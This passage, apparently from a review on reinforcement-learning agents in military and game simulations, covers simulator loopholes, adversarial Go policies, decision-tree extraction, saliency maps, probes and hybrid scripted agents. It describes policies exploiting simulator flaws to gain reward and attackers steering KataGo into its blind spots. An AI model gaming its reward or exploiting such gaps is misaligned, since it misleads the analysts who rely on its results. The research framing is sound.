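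A script running in the same world could have triggered this flaw only by accident. Training tries an enormous number of variations and reinforces those that earn more reward, so a flaw that increases reward becomes more likely to shape the behaviour as training continues.

In a video game, such a trick is a bug that the developers can patch. It can do more harm in a simulator that models reality, because analysts may mistake it for a discovery. Suppose a simulated missile explodes if it is within 30 metres of an aircraft when the program checks the distance, and the two approach each other at 1,000 metres per second. If the program checks every 0.02 seconds, the missile moves 20 metres relative to the aircraft between checks and can't miss on a direct course. If the developers speed up training by checking only every 0.2 seconds, it moves 200 metres between checks. It is within range for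 only 60 of those metres, so about 70% of direct hits become misses. A policy trained in this simulator could learn to fly straight at missiles, and an analyst might take this for a new tactic.

The missile example is invented, but the pressure to run simulations quickly is real. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) point out that RL makes the simulator part of building the agent, and that training in a reasonable time requires the simulator to run faster than real time. In their experience, some software for computer-generated forces becomes inaccurate at that speed. They also see the discovery of new tactics as an attraction of RL. A loophole is hardest to recognise in a new tactic, because nobody has seen the tactic used in reality. Replaying it at normal speed, or in a simulator that another team built independently, would at least expose flaws in the training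 simulation that aren't also present in the replay.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

A policy can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose to an unusual one. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

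The attack won not by playing Go well but by steering the game into a kind of position that rarely arises in normal play, where KataGo made serious mistakes about the safety of its own stones. Without retraining, the same attack also won some games against other strong Go programs, so the weakness was not limited to one network. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

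Self-play helps explain how such a gap can survive. A program that plays itself encounters mostly the positions that its own style of play leads to, and a mistake in a position that never comes up doesn't lose it any games. The attacking program earned its reward by finding those mistakes. Freezing KataGo made this easier, because the attacker could try one strategy after another against an opponent that never adapted.

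The obvious defence is to train the program on the positions that caused trouble. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples but still had the underlying weakness.

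Trainees who meet the same frozen opponent every week can search for its weaknesses as the attacking program did, although they play far fewer games. They can try odd manoeuvres, remember what works and tell each other. Scripts can be exploited too, as when the boss monster stood still while players hid from it. But a developer can look for such gaps by reading the script, and people are unlikely to assume that a simple script has none. KataGo's weakness, by contrast, did not show in its record against normal opponents.

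### What mass testing can settle

Developers can still learn how a particular policy behaves without reading its weights. Once they have frozen it, they can run it millions of times and record what it does. Clary and colleagues recommend running a trained agent for many episodes and reporting the full distribution of its scores, and note that this takes far less computing than training more agents. Black scored each model in one Atlatl experiment over 100,000 games at each level of complexity. If a policy takes the city in 80% of a million independent test games, the margin of error is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

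Besides measuring a success rate, testing can help explain an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues used the permeable wall to decide between two explanations of what their agent did, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the objects in the maze and traced their agents' preferences largely to colour channels. Measurements like these may be enough for an analyst who only needs to know how often an agent will take a city in a defined set of scenarios.

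The argument is strongest against seed variation. Differences between training runs don't affect a user who keeps one frozen policy, and after retraining, the developers can rerun all the tests automatically, which mostly takes computing time.

The choice of tests matters more than their number for detecting that a policy has learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent would have scored very well on a million levels with the coin on the right, but a few dozen levels with the coin elsewhere would have exposed the problem. More runs also can't reveal a flaw in the simulator if every run takes place inside it, because they would only confirm that flying at the missile works there.

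Hostile opponents also make testing harder, because they don't choose situations at random. Suppose a fatal position arises in one of every ten million ordinary games. A test of a million games will miss it about 90% of the time, yet an opponent who knows how to bring it about can use it in every game. Testers can train their own attackers, as the Go researchers did. These attackers can prove that a weakness exists, but if they fail to find one, more training or a different method might still reveal it.

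In many training simulations, the situations a learned policy faces also depend on what people do. No team can run a million sessions with human pilots, so testers have to use simulated ones. The measurements then hold for human trainees only to the extent that the simulated pilots fly like them.

Scripts can go through the same mass tests, and reading them helps testers decide what to test. The Atlatl script, for example, compares the two sides' total health, so a tester who reads it will know to try positions just above and below the point where the totals are equal. With a network, testers have to guess which cues matter, based on the training scenarios and the behaviour they have already seen, unless they can get some of that information from the network itself.

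## Can a learned policy be made readable?

Researchers have tried several ways to make a learned policy readable. Some copy the network's behaviour into a model that people can read, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. Others keep the network and explain its decisions one at a time, or study its internal values while it runs. A useful result has to be faithful to the policy and small enough for a person to follow, and it is less attractive if it makes the agent perform worse.

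### Copying a network into a decision tree

In a decision tree, each internal node compares an input with a threshold, for example whether the ball's height is below 12. The answer determines which node comes next, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. VIPER, a popular method for fitting such a tree to a trained policy, comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It needs the trained network and its action values, and works as follows:

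1. Play some games with the network and record every state. In later rounds, play them with the latest tree instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action could cost.
4. Draw a new data set from the collected states, with heavily weighted states more likely to appear, and fit a tree to it.
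5. Repeat from step 1. After the last round, compare all the trees and keep the best.

Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to positions the network would have avoided. The tree would have no examples of how to recover from them if its data came only from the network's games.

The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the network's own choice and the second term is the value of the worst action available. In the earlier Atlatl example, the network's values were 31 for north-east, 28 for north-west and 12 for staying put, so the weight is 19. If the values were 31, 30 and 29, it would be only 2. This is a crude measure, because it assumes the worst mistake and not the likeliest one. With values of 31, 30 and −50, the weight is 81, although confusing the two best moves costs a single point.

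Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong. The network played from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. A tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21. An earlier method that treats all mistakes as equally bad needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Three nodes were enough for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The policy for a simulated running robot was harder to copy. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% less than the network.

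The loss in performance was therefore small, but the trees were not always easy to read. The Pong tree contains 384 comparisons, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 in Pong, while one with 31 nodes only broke even with its opponent. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

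### What a proof about the tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. They built a simplified Pong in which one paddle keeps a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen, and extracted a 31-node tree that played it perfectly. They then wrote the tree and the game's physics as linear inequalities and used an automated solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle.

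The tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle sometimes moved back and forth and missed it. The original network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced a fault that ordinary play had not exposed. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree with a safer action for this case. In less than five seconds, the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its speed stays within set limits.

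The proof applies only to the tree, so a team that wants the guarantee has to run the tree, not the network, in its simulation. The proof also requires equations for the game. Bastani and colleagues had none for the Atari version of Pong, so they could only check how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds for each state. For a neural network, the same kind of check took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and did not finish within an hour on the fifth.

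For cart-pole, the proof that the pole stays up covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics. A wargame with many units and random combat results would be much harder to model for such a proof. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends tree extraction to several agents, but this doesn't make the wargame itself easier to model.

### How 95% fidelity can hide a fatal difference

A common measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the extracted model and the network choose the same action. Suppose a learned fighter makes 100 decisions in each mission, flying on towards its target in 95 of them and turning away from an approaching missile in the other five. A decision tree that always chooses "fly on" would agree with the network 95% of the time, but the first missile would destroy an aircraft controlled by that tree because it would never turn away.

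A second tree turns away from every missile but takes a slightly different route in 20 of the routine states. Its fidelity is only 80%, yet it survives and reaches the target. Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity and performance can differ greatly by constructing a game in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns nothing, while another that differs in almost every state earns nearly the full reward.

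VIPER's weights are meant to correct for this. Suppose that in a routine state flying on is worth 50 and a detour 49, while in a missile state turning away is worth 50 and flying on 0. The weights are the differences between these values, 1 for each routine state and 50 for each missile state. The five missile states have a total weight of 250, against 95 for the 95 routine states, so they make up about 72% of the new data set. The tree that always flies on would match only about 28% of it.

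The correction works only if the network's values are roughly right and the dangerous situation appears in the data. VIPER collected only 800 games for its Pong tree, and a tree built from so few games can miss rare weaknesses like KataGo's even if it otherwise copies the network very well. Reporting fidelity separately for each kind of situation makes such gaps easier to see. In the fighter example, fidelity is 100% for routine flight and 0% for missiles.

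### Programs and logic rules

Trees are the most common form of extracted policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that fit a readable model to an existing policy. Half of them produce decision trees, nine produce graphs, five produce programs, and a few produce rules or equations. The survey has no category for behaviour trees, although they would suit a game studio whose designers already use them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* proposes programs that people can edit, which would restore one of the main advantages of a script.

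Another 54 works in the survey learn a readable policy from the start. This avoids the fidelity problem, because there is no second model to compare with the first, but training can be harder. Bastani and colleagues tried one method that trains a tree directly on cart-pole. It scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER's tree scored 200. Other methods, discussed in the next section, keep hand-written rules in place during learning.

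In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues extracted rules from two agents they had trained to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. They defined a vocabulary for describing a situation, including what the agent is carrying and the direction and distance of nearby shelves. They then translated recordings of the agents' behaviour into this vocabulary, and a program searched for the shortest set of rules that fitted the recordings.

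The rules for one agent fill only ten lines. One rule is that the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Another is that it moves forward if it is carrying such a shelf and the other agent is somewhere to the east. The second rule is easy to read, but it is hard to see what purpose the behaviour serves.

The rules also left most of the agents' behaviour unexplained. Veronese and colleagues measured an activation rate, the share of the agents' actions that the rules also produce. For the full set of rules it peaked at almost 30%. Rules for loading a shelf did better than rules for moving, perhaps because an agent can reach the same place by many combinations of moves. In larger warehouses the rates generally fell, although the loading rules held up fairly well. The measure is lenient because it doesn't penalise rules for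 producing additional, wrong actions, so a rule set that produced every action in every situation would score 100%.

Extracted rules and trees can only use concepts that someone has supplied. VIPER's Pong tree, for example, benefited from receiving the ball's position directly. A tree for Atlatl with only the network's 18 grids as input would have to test one hexagon at a time. Expressing "move towards the nearest city" could then take a huge number of nodes, unless a developer added the distance to the nearest city as an input.

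### Explaining one decision at a time

A saliency map colours each part of an agent's input according to how much the network's output changes when that part changes. For an Atari game, the software might blur one patch of the screen at a time and record the effect. This doesn't alter the policy, so the agent performs as well as before. People often interpret the brightest areas as what the agent is attending to.

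In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support.

They then tested some explanations of this kind themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a well-known explanation of trained agents' play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. One agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became fainter when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. The map depended on the tunnel's location, which was not part of the explanation.

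In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map was often bright around the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four different ways, and the agent's performance suffered to different degrees, so the map had correctly picked out an input that mattered. But the maps looked much the same however badly the agent played, so they could not show how it used the score. The researchers also tested whether the agent paid more attention to nearby enemies, and found that moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

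Although these experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, the objection is general. A saliency map can suggest an explanation, but someone still has to test it by changing the game, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made the CoinRun wall permeable.

Reward decomposition gives a more direct account of why an agent prefers one action to another. Developers divide the reward into types and train a separate value estimate for each. The total value of an action is their sum:

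$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the Atlatl network's value of 31 for north-east consists of 40 for damage to the enemy, 6 for holding cities and −15 for friendly losses. The value of 28 for north-west consists of 10, 25 and −7. The unit goes north-east because 30 more points for damage outweigh 19 fewer for cities and 8 more lost to enemy fire. This explanation is short, and it is faithful because these numbers determine the choice. However, it doesn't show why the network predicts 40 points for damage, and developers can't explain a network this way if they trained it with a single undivided reward.

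The separate values can also expose errors. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built an agent for a small strategy game and displayed its values as bars. The bars showed that the agent often predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and its value estimates still reflected the risk of such attacks after they had stopped. The agent's choice of targets looked sensible, so the error would have been hard to find by watching it play.

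Estimates of future reward explain an action only if the agent uses them to choose it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore treats an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes as separate things to explain. The predictions determine behaviour in a Deep Q-Network but did not in the CoinRun agent, which is why its critic was misleading about where the agent would go.

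A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have made the agent act differently. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives the example of a simulated soldier who has to protect a villager from skeletons. If the villager were three tiles closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton first. Anyone can check this claim by moving the villager and running the policy again, which is a clear advantage over an interpretation of a saliency map. However, finding the smallest change that alters the agent's action can take a lot of computing, and the answer applies to only one situation. Removing a city might turn an Atlatl unit towards the enemy on one board and have no effect on another.

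### Looking for plans inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies the internal workings of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. One bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, but it has a memory that holds 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of the network's three layers.

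The researchers suspected that these numbers recorded what the agent would do. They tested this by training probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. One kind of probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had apparently already computed much of this information.

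The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were using the time to improve a plan.

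A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues tested for this by editing the agent's memory. They designed levels where the agent would normally take a short route over a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never step here" on the squares of the short route, and its pattern for stepping onto a square at the start of the long route.

With these edits in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Edits to the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. In the first layer, the box edits were less effective, working 56.2% of the time compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

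This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted how the agent's behaviour would change and then saw it happen. The arrows are also easy to read, and the network plays exactly as before unless someone edits it. But the arrows describe only part of what the network does. The plans often had small gaps, and the arrows alone don't show how the network compares routes.

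Sokoban was also a favourable case. The whole board is visible, nothing happens at random, there is no opponent, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. The researchers had to guess which concepts to look for, which was fairly natural on such a board. They found similar evidence in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. In a wargame, an agent's plan may change as soon as the enemy moves, even if the plan is perfectly readable.

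### Do explanations help people predict an agent?

Anderson and colleagues tested their reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no background in AI. One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions.

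The group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither, but its predictions were not consistently better. Prediction accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving over the session. Every group did worse than random guessing in two cases where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies.

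At three other decisions, the participants who had seen both explanations made the worst predictions and those who had seen neither made the best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which many people would guess without an explanation. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and decided against the obvious answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

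Participants had to make each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so the study tested whether earlier explanations helped with a new situation, which is what an instructor would need. It is easier to help people predict a decision by explaining that same decision. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations that a language model wrote using the paper's method than with no explanation or with two alternative kinds of generated explanation. Their accuracy with the method's explanations did not differ significantly from their accuracy with explanations written by human experts.

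The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, depending on the comparison. If people had been right 30% of the time without help, for example, odds 4 times higher would bring them to about 63%. Part of the gain over no explanation could come from having a second try, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the alternative explanations, because those participants also predicted twice. The result is compatible with Anderson and colleagues' findings, because an explanation can make the next action much clearer without teaching people enough to predict the agent in a different situation.

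Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Schuff and colleagues' experiment supports them, since the explanations changed only how predictable the review classifier felt to participants. Trust ratings have a similar weakness as a measure of understanding.

Predicting the next action is an objective test, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that it has problems. The right answer may be easy to guess, and researchers have to leave the next action out of the explanation, even when a user would want to know it. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone can predict many of them correctly without understanding the goal.

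They also suggest testing whether people can identify the agent's goal, its next sub-goal, or a change that would make it act differently. For the goal test, developers train several policies with different rewards and ask participants which one they are watching. In Atlatl, one policy could earn points only for holding cities and another only for damaging enemy units. An analyst who could tell them apart early in a game would know something useful about the rest of it, even if they couldn't predict each move.

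## Does combining scripts with learning keep the behaviour predictable?

Developers can give a network fewer decisions to make, instead of trying to explain it after training. In a hybrid agent, a learned component makes some decisions and hand-written rules make the rest, so someone who has read the rules should be able to predict at least part of what the agent does. How much they can predict depends mostly on which decisions the developers leave to the learned component and how often it makes a new one.

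### Learning which rules to use

Dynamic scripting leaves the writing of rules to people and uses learning only to select among them. Pieter Spronck developed it for video games, where studios rarely used learning because it could produce unwanted behaviour. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, applied it to two blue fighters that had to shoot down a red one without losing either aircraft. Each blue fighter learned separately, as follows:

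1. People write a rulebase, in this case 31 if-then rules for each aircraft. Every rule has a fixed priority and a starting weight of 50.
2. Before an encounter, the program draws six rules at random, favouring those with higher weights. These six form the script, together with some default rules that every script includes.
3. The script controls the aircraft for the whole encounter. If several rules match at once, the one with the highest priority applies. If their priorities are equal, the one with the highest weight applies.
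4. After the encounter, the program calculates a fitness score from the result and uses it to raise or lower the weights of the rules that fired.
5. The program then draws a new script for the next encounter.

Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, give a simple formula for the change in a rule's weight:

$$\Delta w = \max\bigl(-25,\; 50\,(2F-1)\bigr)$$

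The fitness $F$ is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so a win adds 50 to a rule's weight and a loss subtracts 25. If one rule's weight rises from 50 to 100 while the other 30 stay at 50, the chance that the program draws it first rises from 1 in 31 to 1 in 16. Since a win adds twice as much as a loss subtracts, a rule that fires in every encounter gains weight on average as long as the team wins more than a third of them. Its weight rises by the same amount whether it caused the win or merely fired during the encounter.

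Every action the fighter can take comes from a rule that a person wrote, but predicting which script it will use next is much harder. There are 736,281 ways to choose six rules from 31. While the weights are equal, the draw has about 19.5 bits of entropy, although many of these scripts would behave alike in most situations. Once the program has drawn a script, an instructor can read it, but a trainee has to work it out during the fight.

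Learning reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Toubman and colleagues thought it unlikely that the method would settle on a single script. In their 2014 experiment, a rule that made the lead aircraft fly at right angles to an enemy's radar to avoid detection had the highest average weight at the end of training, 386.7. If the other 30 rules still had an average weight of 50, the draw would leave even this rule out of more than a fifth of scripts.

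The weights are a readable summary of what the program has learned. In another version of the experiment, the two blue fighters could send each other messages about what they were doing. The lead's weights then most favoured turning towards an enemy that its wingman was evading, while the wingman's favoured evasive moves when the lead was trying to avoid detection. After the first 100 encounters, this pair won 63% of its fights against a red fighter that kept changing tactics, compared with 53% for a pair without messages. Toubman and colleagues attribute the caution largely to the scoring, which counted an encounter as lost if red hit either aircraft.

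Readable rules can still combine badly, as they did in the fighters that kept switching between attack and defence. A script of six rules contains only 15 pairs, but the draw can put any two of the 31 rules together, so a developer must check 465 pairs, plus their combinations with the default rules.

The version in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* reduces this problem by building finite-state machines. The researchers divided an existing air-combat tactic into ten states and wrote eight alternative versions of some of them, making 18 rules. The program draws one version of each state, so every script is a complete state machine. This allows at most 256 machines for each aircraft, and a developer could test each one before trainees face it. However, two aircraft that learn separately can still form up to 65,536 pairs of machines.

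Even with so few options, performance could change abruptly. Two aircraft using the original tactic won 13% of their fights against an opponent designed to beat it. The adaptive pair won about half at first and about 80% between encounters 28 and 42, then fell back to about half. Toubman and colleagues call this a certain brittleness and suspect random factors in the simulation, such as whether a missile hits. Each percentage is an average of only ten repetitions, so small changes aren't informative, but the rise lasted for about 15 encounters. An instructor could therefore face an opponent that becomes much weaker from one session to the next, even though nobody has changed a rule.

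Stopping the weight updates alone would not prevent this, because the draw would still be random. Developers can instead pick one good script and keep it, but they then have an ordinary script that no longer adapts to the trainee. The next section, on validation, discusses whether pilots find such opponents convincing.

### A learned manager for scripted units

In dynamic scripting, learning affects how an aircraft fights. Black and Darken leave the fighting to a script and let learning decide where it takes place. Their hybrid for Atlatl groups the units in threes and gives each group a manager, a Deep Q-Network with no piece of its own on the board. The manager picks one of 49 objective areas, whose centres form a seven-by-seven grid over the board. Each area consists of a central hexagon and the two rings around it, 19 hexagons in all unless it crosses the edge of the board. The units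 then follow these rules:

- A unit outside the area moves to the hexagon nearest to it, unless an enemy is in range, in which case the unit attacks.
- A unit inside the area follows the ordinary Atlatl script, but takes account only of what is inside the area. The one exception is that it can attack an adjacent enemy just beyond the edge.
- When all the surviving units of the group have reached the area, the manager picks again.

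The manager receives a reward for the period since its last order:

$$R = \max(R_m - P,\, 0)\,\frac{S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}}} + B$$

$R_m$ is the score the group's units earned from combat and cities. The penalty $P$ is 25 points if the manager chose the same area as another manager, and otherwise zero. The fraction is the share of the group's original strength that remains, and $B$ is a bonus of 25 points at the end of the game. Because the first term can't fall below zero, a period that ends 10 points down earns the same reward as one that ends 200 points down, although heavy losses also shrink later rewards. Someone who expects the manager always to prefer the smaller loss may therefore mispredict its behaviour.

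Black and Darken tested this design on ten-by-ten boards with six or nine units a side and one or two cities. They trained a manager from each of five seeds for ten million steps. Each seed generated ten scenarios, which training repeated in turn, always with the ordinary scripted agent as the opponent. The evaluation used the same scenario seeds and the same opponent, with 100,000 games for each seed. For comparison, the ordinary script and an RL agent that chose every unit's action directly each played the same number of games. The mean scores were:

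| Seed | Script | RL alone | Hybrid | Hybrid minus script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 | 712.0 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 | 734.8 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 | 418.3 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 | 130.5 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1051.1 | 493.1 | 230.2 |
| Mean of the five rows | 44.8 | −603.4 | 490.0 | 445.2 |

The script's published average is −0.904, but its five rows average 44.84. Black's dissertation contains the same rows and average, and neither document explains the difference. The published averages for the other two agents match their rows. If the script's rows are right, the hybrid leads it by about 445 points rather than 491, and the ranking is unchanged.

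### How far the scores can be trusted

The hybrid beat the script on every seed, but its score ranged from 13 to 692. Part of this range reflects the scenarios, which changed with the seed. Both did worst on the fourth seed. Comparing the two on the same seed removes part of the scenario effect, but the hybrid's advantage still ranged from 131 to 735 points.

Black and Darken report p-values below 0.001 for all 15 of their comparisons. With 100,000 games a side, even a small difference would produce p-values that low, and they apply only to these particular trained agents. For comparing the two designs in general, the sample is only five managers. If the designs were equally good, the hybrid would win on all five seeds about 3% of the time. Its five wins are therefore decent evidence that it was better in this set-up, but much weaker evidence than the p-values suggest.

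The set-up also favoured the hybrid. In the evaluation, it played the ten scenarios it had trained on about 10,000 times each, against the opponent it had trained to beat. A manager could therefore do well by learning a good sequence of orders for each scenario. Black and Darken claim that the hybrid can adapt to unforeseen challenges, but the evaluation included none. Black reports that the managers had failed to generalise to scenarios that never repeat, and suggests that longer training might help.

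The score of −603 for RL alone is also weak evidence about RL in general. That agent had to control every unit on a larger board than earlier RL agents in Atlatl had handled well, and its learning curves were still rising when training stopped. Black and Darken did not expect it to do well. The result suggests that, in the same number of training steps, choosing areas was much easier to learn than choosing every move.

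Black and Darken say their hybrid blends predictability and adaptability, and they built it partly because RL agents are hard to interpret and trust. But they measured only scores, and did not have anyone predict the hybrid's moves, read its orders or rate their trust in it.

The published standard errors allow a rough check on how well someone could forecast the score of a single game, which is one kind of predictability. A standard error from 100,000 independent games is the standard deviation divided by about 316. The hybrid's scores therefore had standard deviations of roughly 760 to 1,080 points, compared with 660 to 980 for the script, and they varied more than the script's on four of the five seeds. Some of this spread comes from mixing ten scenarios, so a forecaster who knew the scenario could probably do better with either agent.

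On the fourth seed, the standard error for the agent that used only RL rounds to zero, so its scores varied by less than about 16 points. It lost by nearly the same margin every time, and in this sense it was the most predictable agent in the experiment.

### What someone who has read the script can foresee

In the earlier Atlatl example, a unit had an enemy three hexagons to the east and a city three hexagons to the north-west, and in the offensive posture the ordinary script sent it north-east, between the two. In the hybrid, the same unit could do several things:

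- If the unit is in an area that includes the city, it goes north-west.
- If the unit is in an area that includes the enemy, and it is strong enough to be in the offensive posture, it goes east.
- If its area is somewhere to the south, it turns its back on both and goes south.

An area is five hexagons across, and the enemy and the city are six hexagons apart, so no area can include both. The unit will go north-east only if the manager sends it there. Someone who learned the ordinary script but didn't know about the manager would often predict the unit's moves wrongly.

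Someone who knows the current area can predict that the unit will head for it, attack any enemy that comes into range on the way, and use the familiar scoring rules once inside. They can also predict that one unit repeatedly fighting on the way will delay the next order for the whole group. If a unit compares only the forces inside its area, as the description implies, a hit at the far end of the board can no longer change its posture, so its behaviour is easier to follow in that respect than under the original script.

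The script does not help an observer predict which area the manager will choose next. Without knowing the manager's preferences, the observer faces 49 options at each choice, or about 5.6 bits of uncertainty. The network's inputs, 17 seven-by-seven grids, are coarser than those of the RL agent that controls every unit, but its weights are no easier to interpret.

The order is easy to display, and Black's dissertation has pictures of the board with the area shaded. An instructor with such a display would know where a group was going until its next order, but not why. An opponent without the display can infer part of the order from the units' movements, especially if the units converge from different sides. But the areas overlap heavily, so several may fit the same movements.

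A trainer can therefore predict which way a unit will turn next almost as well as with a pure script, provided the display shows the area. The loss of predictability is much greater for an analyst who wants to know whether the agent will take a city, because that depends largely on the manager.

How often the learned part chooses also matters. In another of Black's designs, a program switches among eight complete behaviour models, four scripts and four RL policies. Before every action, a neural network for each model predicts the score that model would achieve, and the model with the highest prediction chooses the action. On five-by-five boards, this combination averaged about 131 points over 100,000 games, compared with about 80 for the best single script. This test was harder than the manager's in one respect, because no scenario was deliberately repeated.

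Scripts produced 75.6% of this agent's choices, but someone who had read all four scripts would still need to know which model was controlling the agent, and that could change with every action. The manager's units at least follow the same order until they have all arrived.

### Learned modules inside a behaviour tree

Gotojuch gives learning a smaller role, replacing single decisions in a behaviour tree with small networks. Gotojuch tested this in *60 Seconds!*, a commercial video game in which the player has a minute to collect items and reach the exit. One learned module chose the next behaviour from five options: wait, explore, collect, deposit or evacuate. The other chose which of 21 item types to go for. Hand-written parts of the tree found routes and carried out the actions.

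The design builds on a formal result. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, showed how to add a learned component to a tree that is known to be safe and to reach its goal, without losing either guarantee, even if the component itself is unreliable. Their example was an inverted pendulum. Gotojuch adapted their design into a branch that works as follows:

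1. A scripted condition decides whether the branch should run at all.
2. Further conditions test whether it is safe to use the network, for example whether the computer is fast enough. If a test fails, a scripted fallback makes the decision.
3. If the tests succeed, the network makes the decision. If it fails to produce one, the fallback takes over.

Gotojuch added the fallback in the last step. It gives the agent a decision even after a crash or on a slow computer. It doesn't protect against a valid but bad decision unless a designer has written a condition that catches it.

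In tests, the fully scripted tree reached the exit in time in 57% of 1,000 games, while the version with both learned modules did so in only 12 to 15%, depending on the round of training. The module that chose the next behaviour caused most of this drop, so Gotojuch put the scripted version of that decision back. With only the item choice learned, the best agent reached the exit in 51% of games, and its median collection score was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for the script.

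The scripted version picks at random from the items the agent has seen. The trained network therefore did worse than chance at its one task, and the fallback did not prevent this because the network was still producing decisions.

Poor training may explain much of this. Gotojuch had tens of thousands of recordings of skilled players for the networks to imitate, but the learning software kept crashing. The first round of training used only 180 recordings for one module and 100 for the other. The results show that the design works in a commercial game, but they are weak evidence of how well it could play with better training.

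Gotojuch then tested the best agent on five new levels. It reached the exit in 59% of games, compared with 89% for the 18,947 people who played the same levels. The agent's performance did not collapse on unfamiliar levels, but learning can explain little of that, because everything except the choice of item was scripted.

Gotojuch did not test whether people could predict the agent either. A learned module could make the agent more predictable here, because the script it replaces picks items at random. If the network consistently picked certain items, someone who had watched it for a while could predict its choices more easily, even without being able to read its weights.

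A designer can also make particular outcomes predictable by putting rules above the learned module. For example, a condition near the top of the tree could send the agent to the exit whenever the remaining time is barely enough to get there. Anyone who read that condition would know when the agent would leave, whichever item the network had chosen.

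## How is the behaviour of each kind of agent validated?

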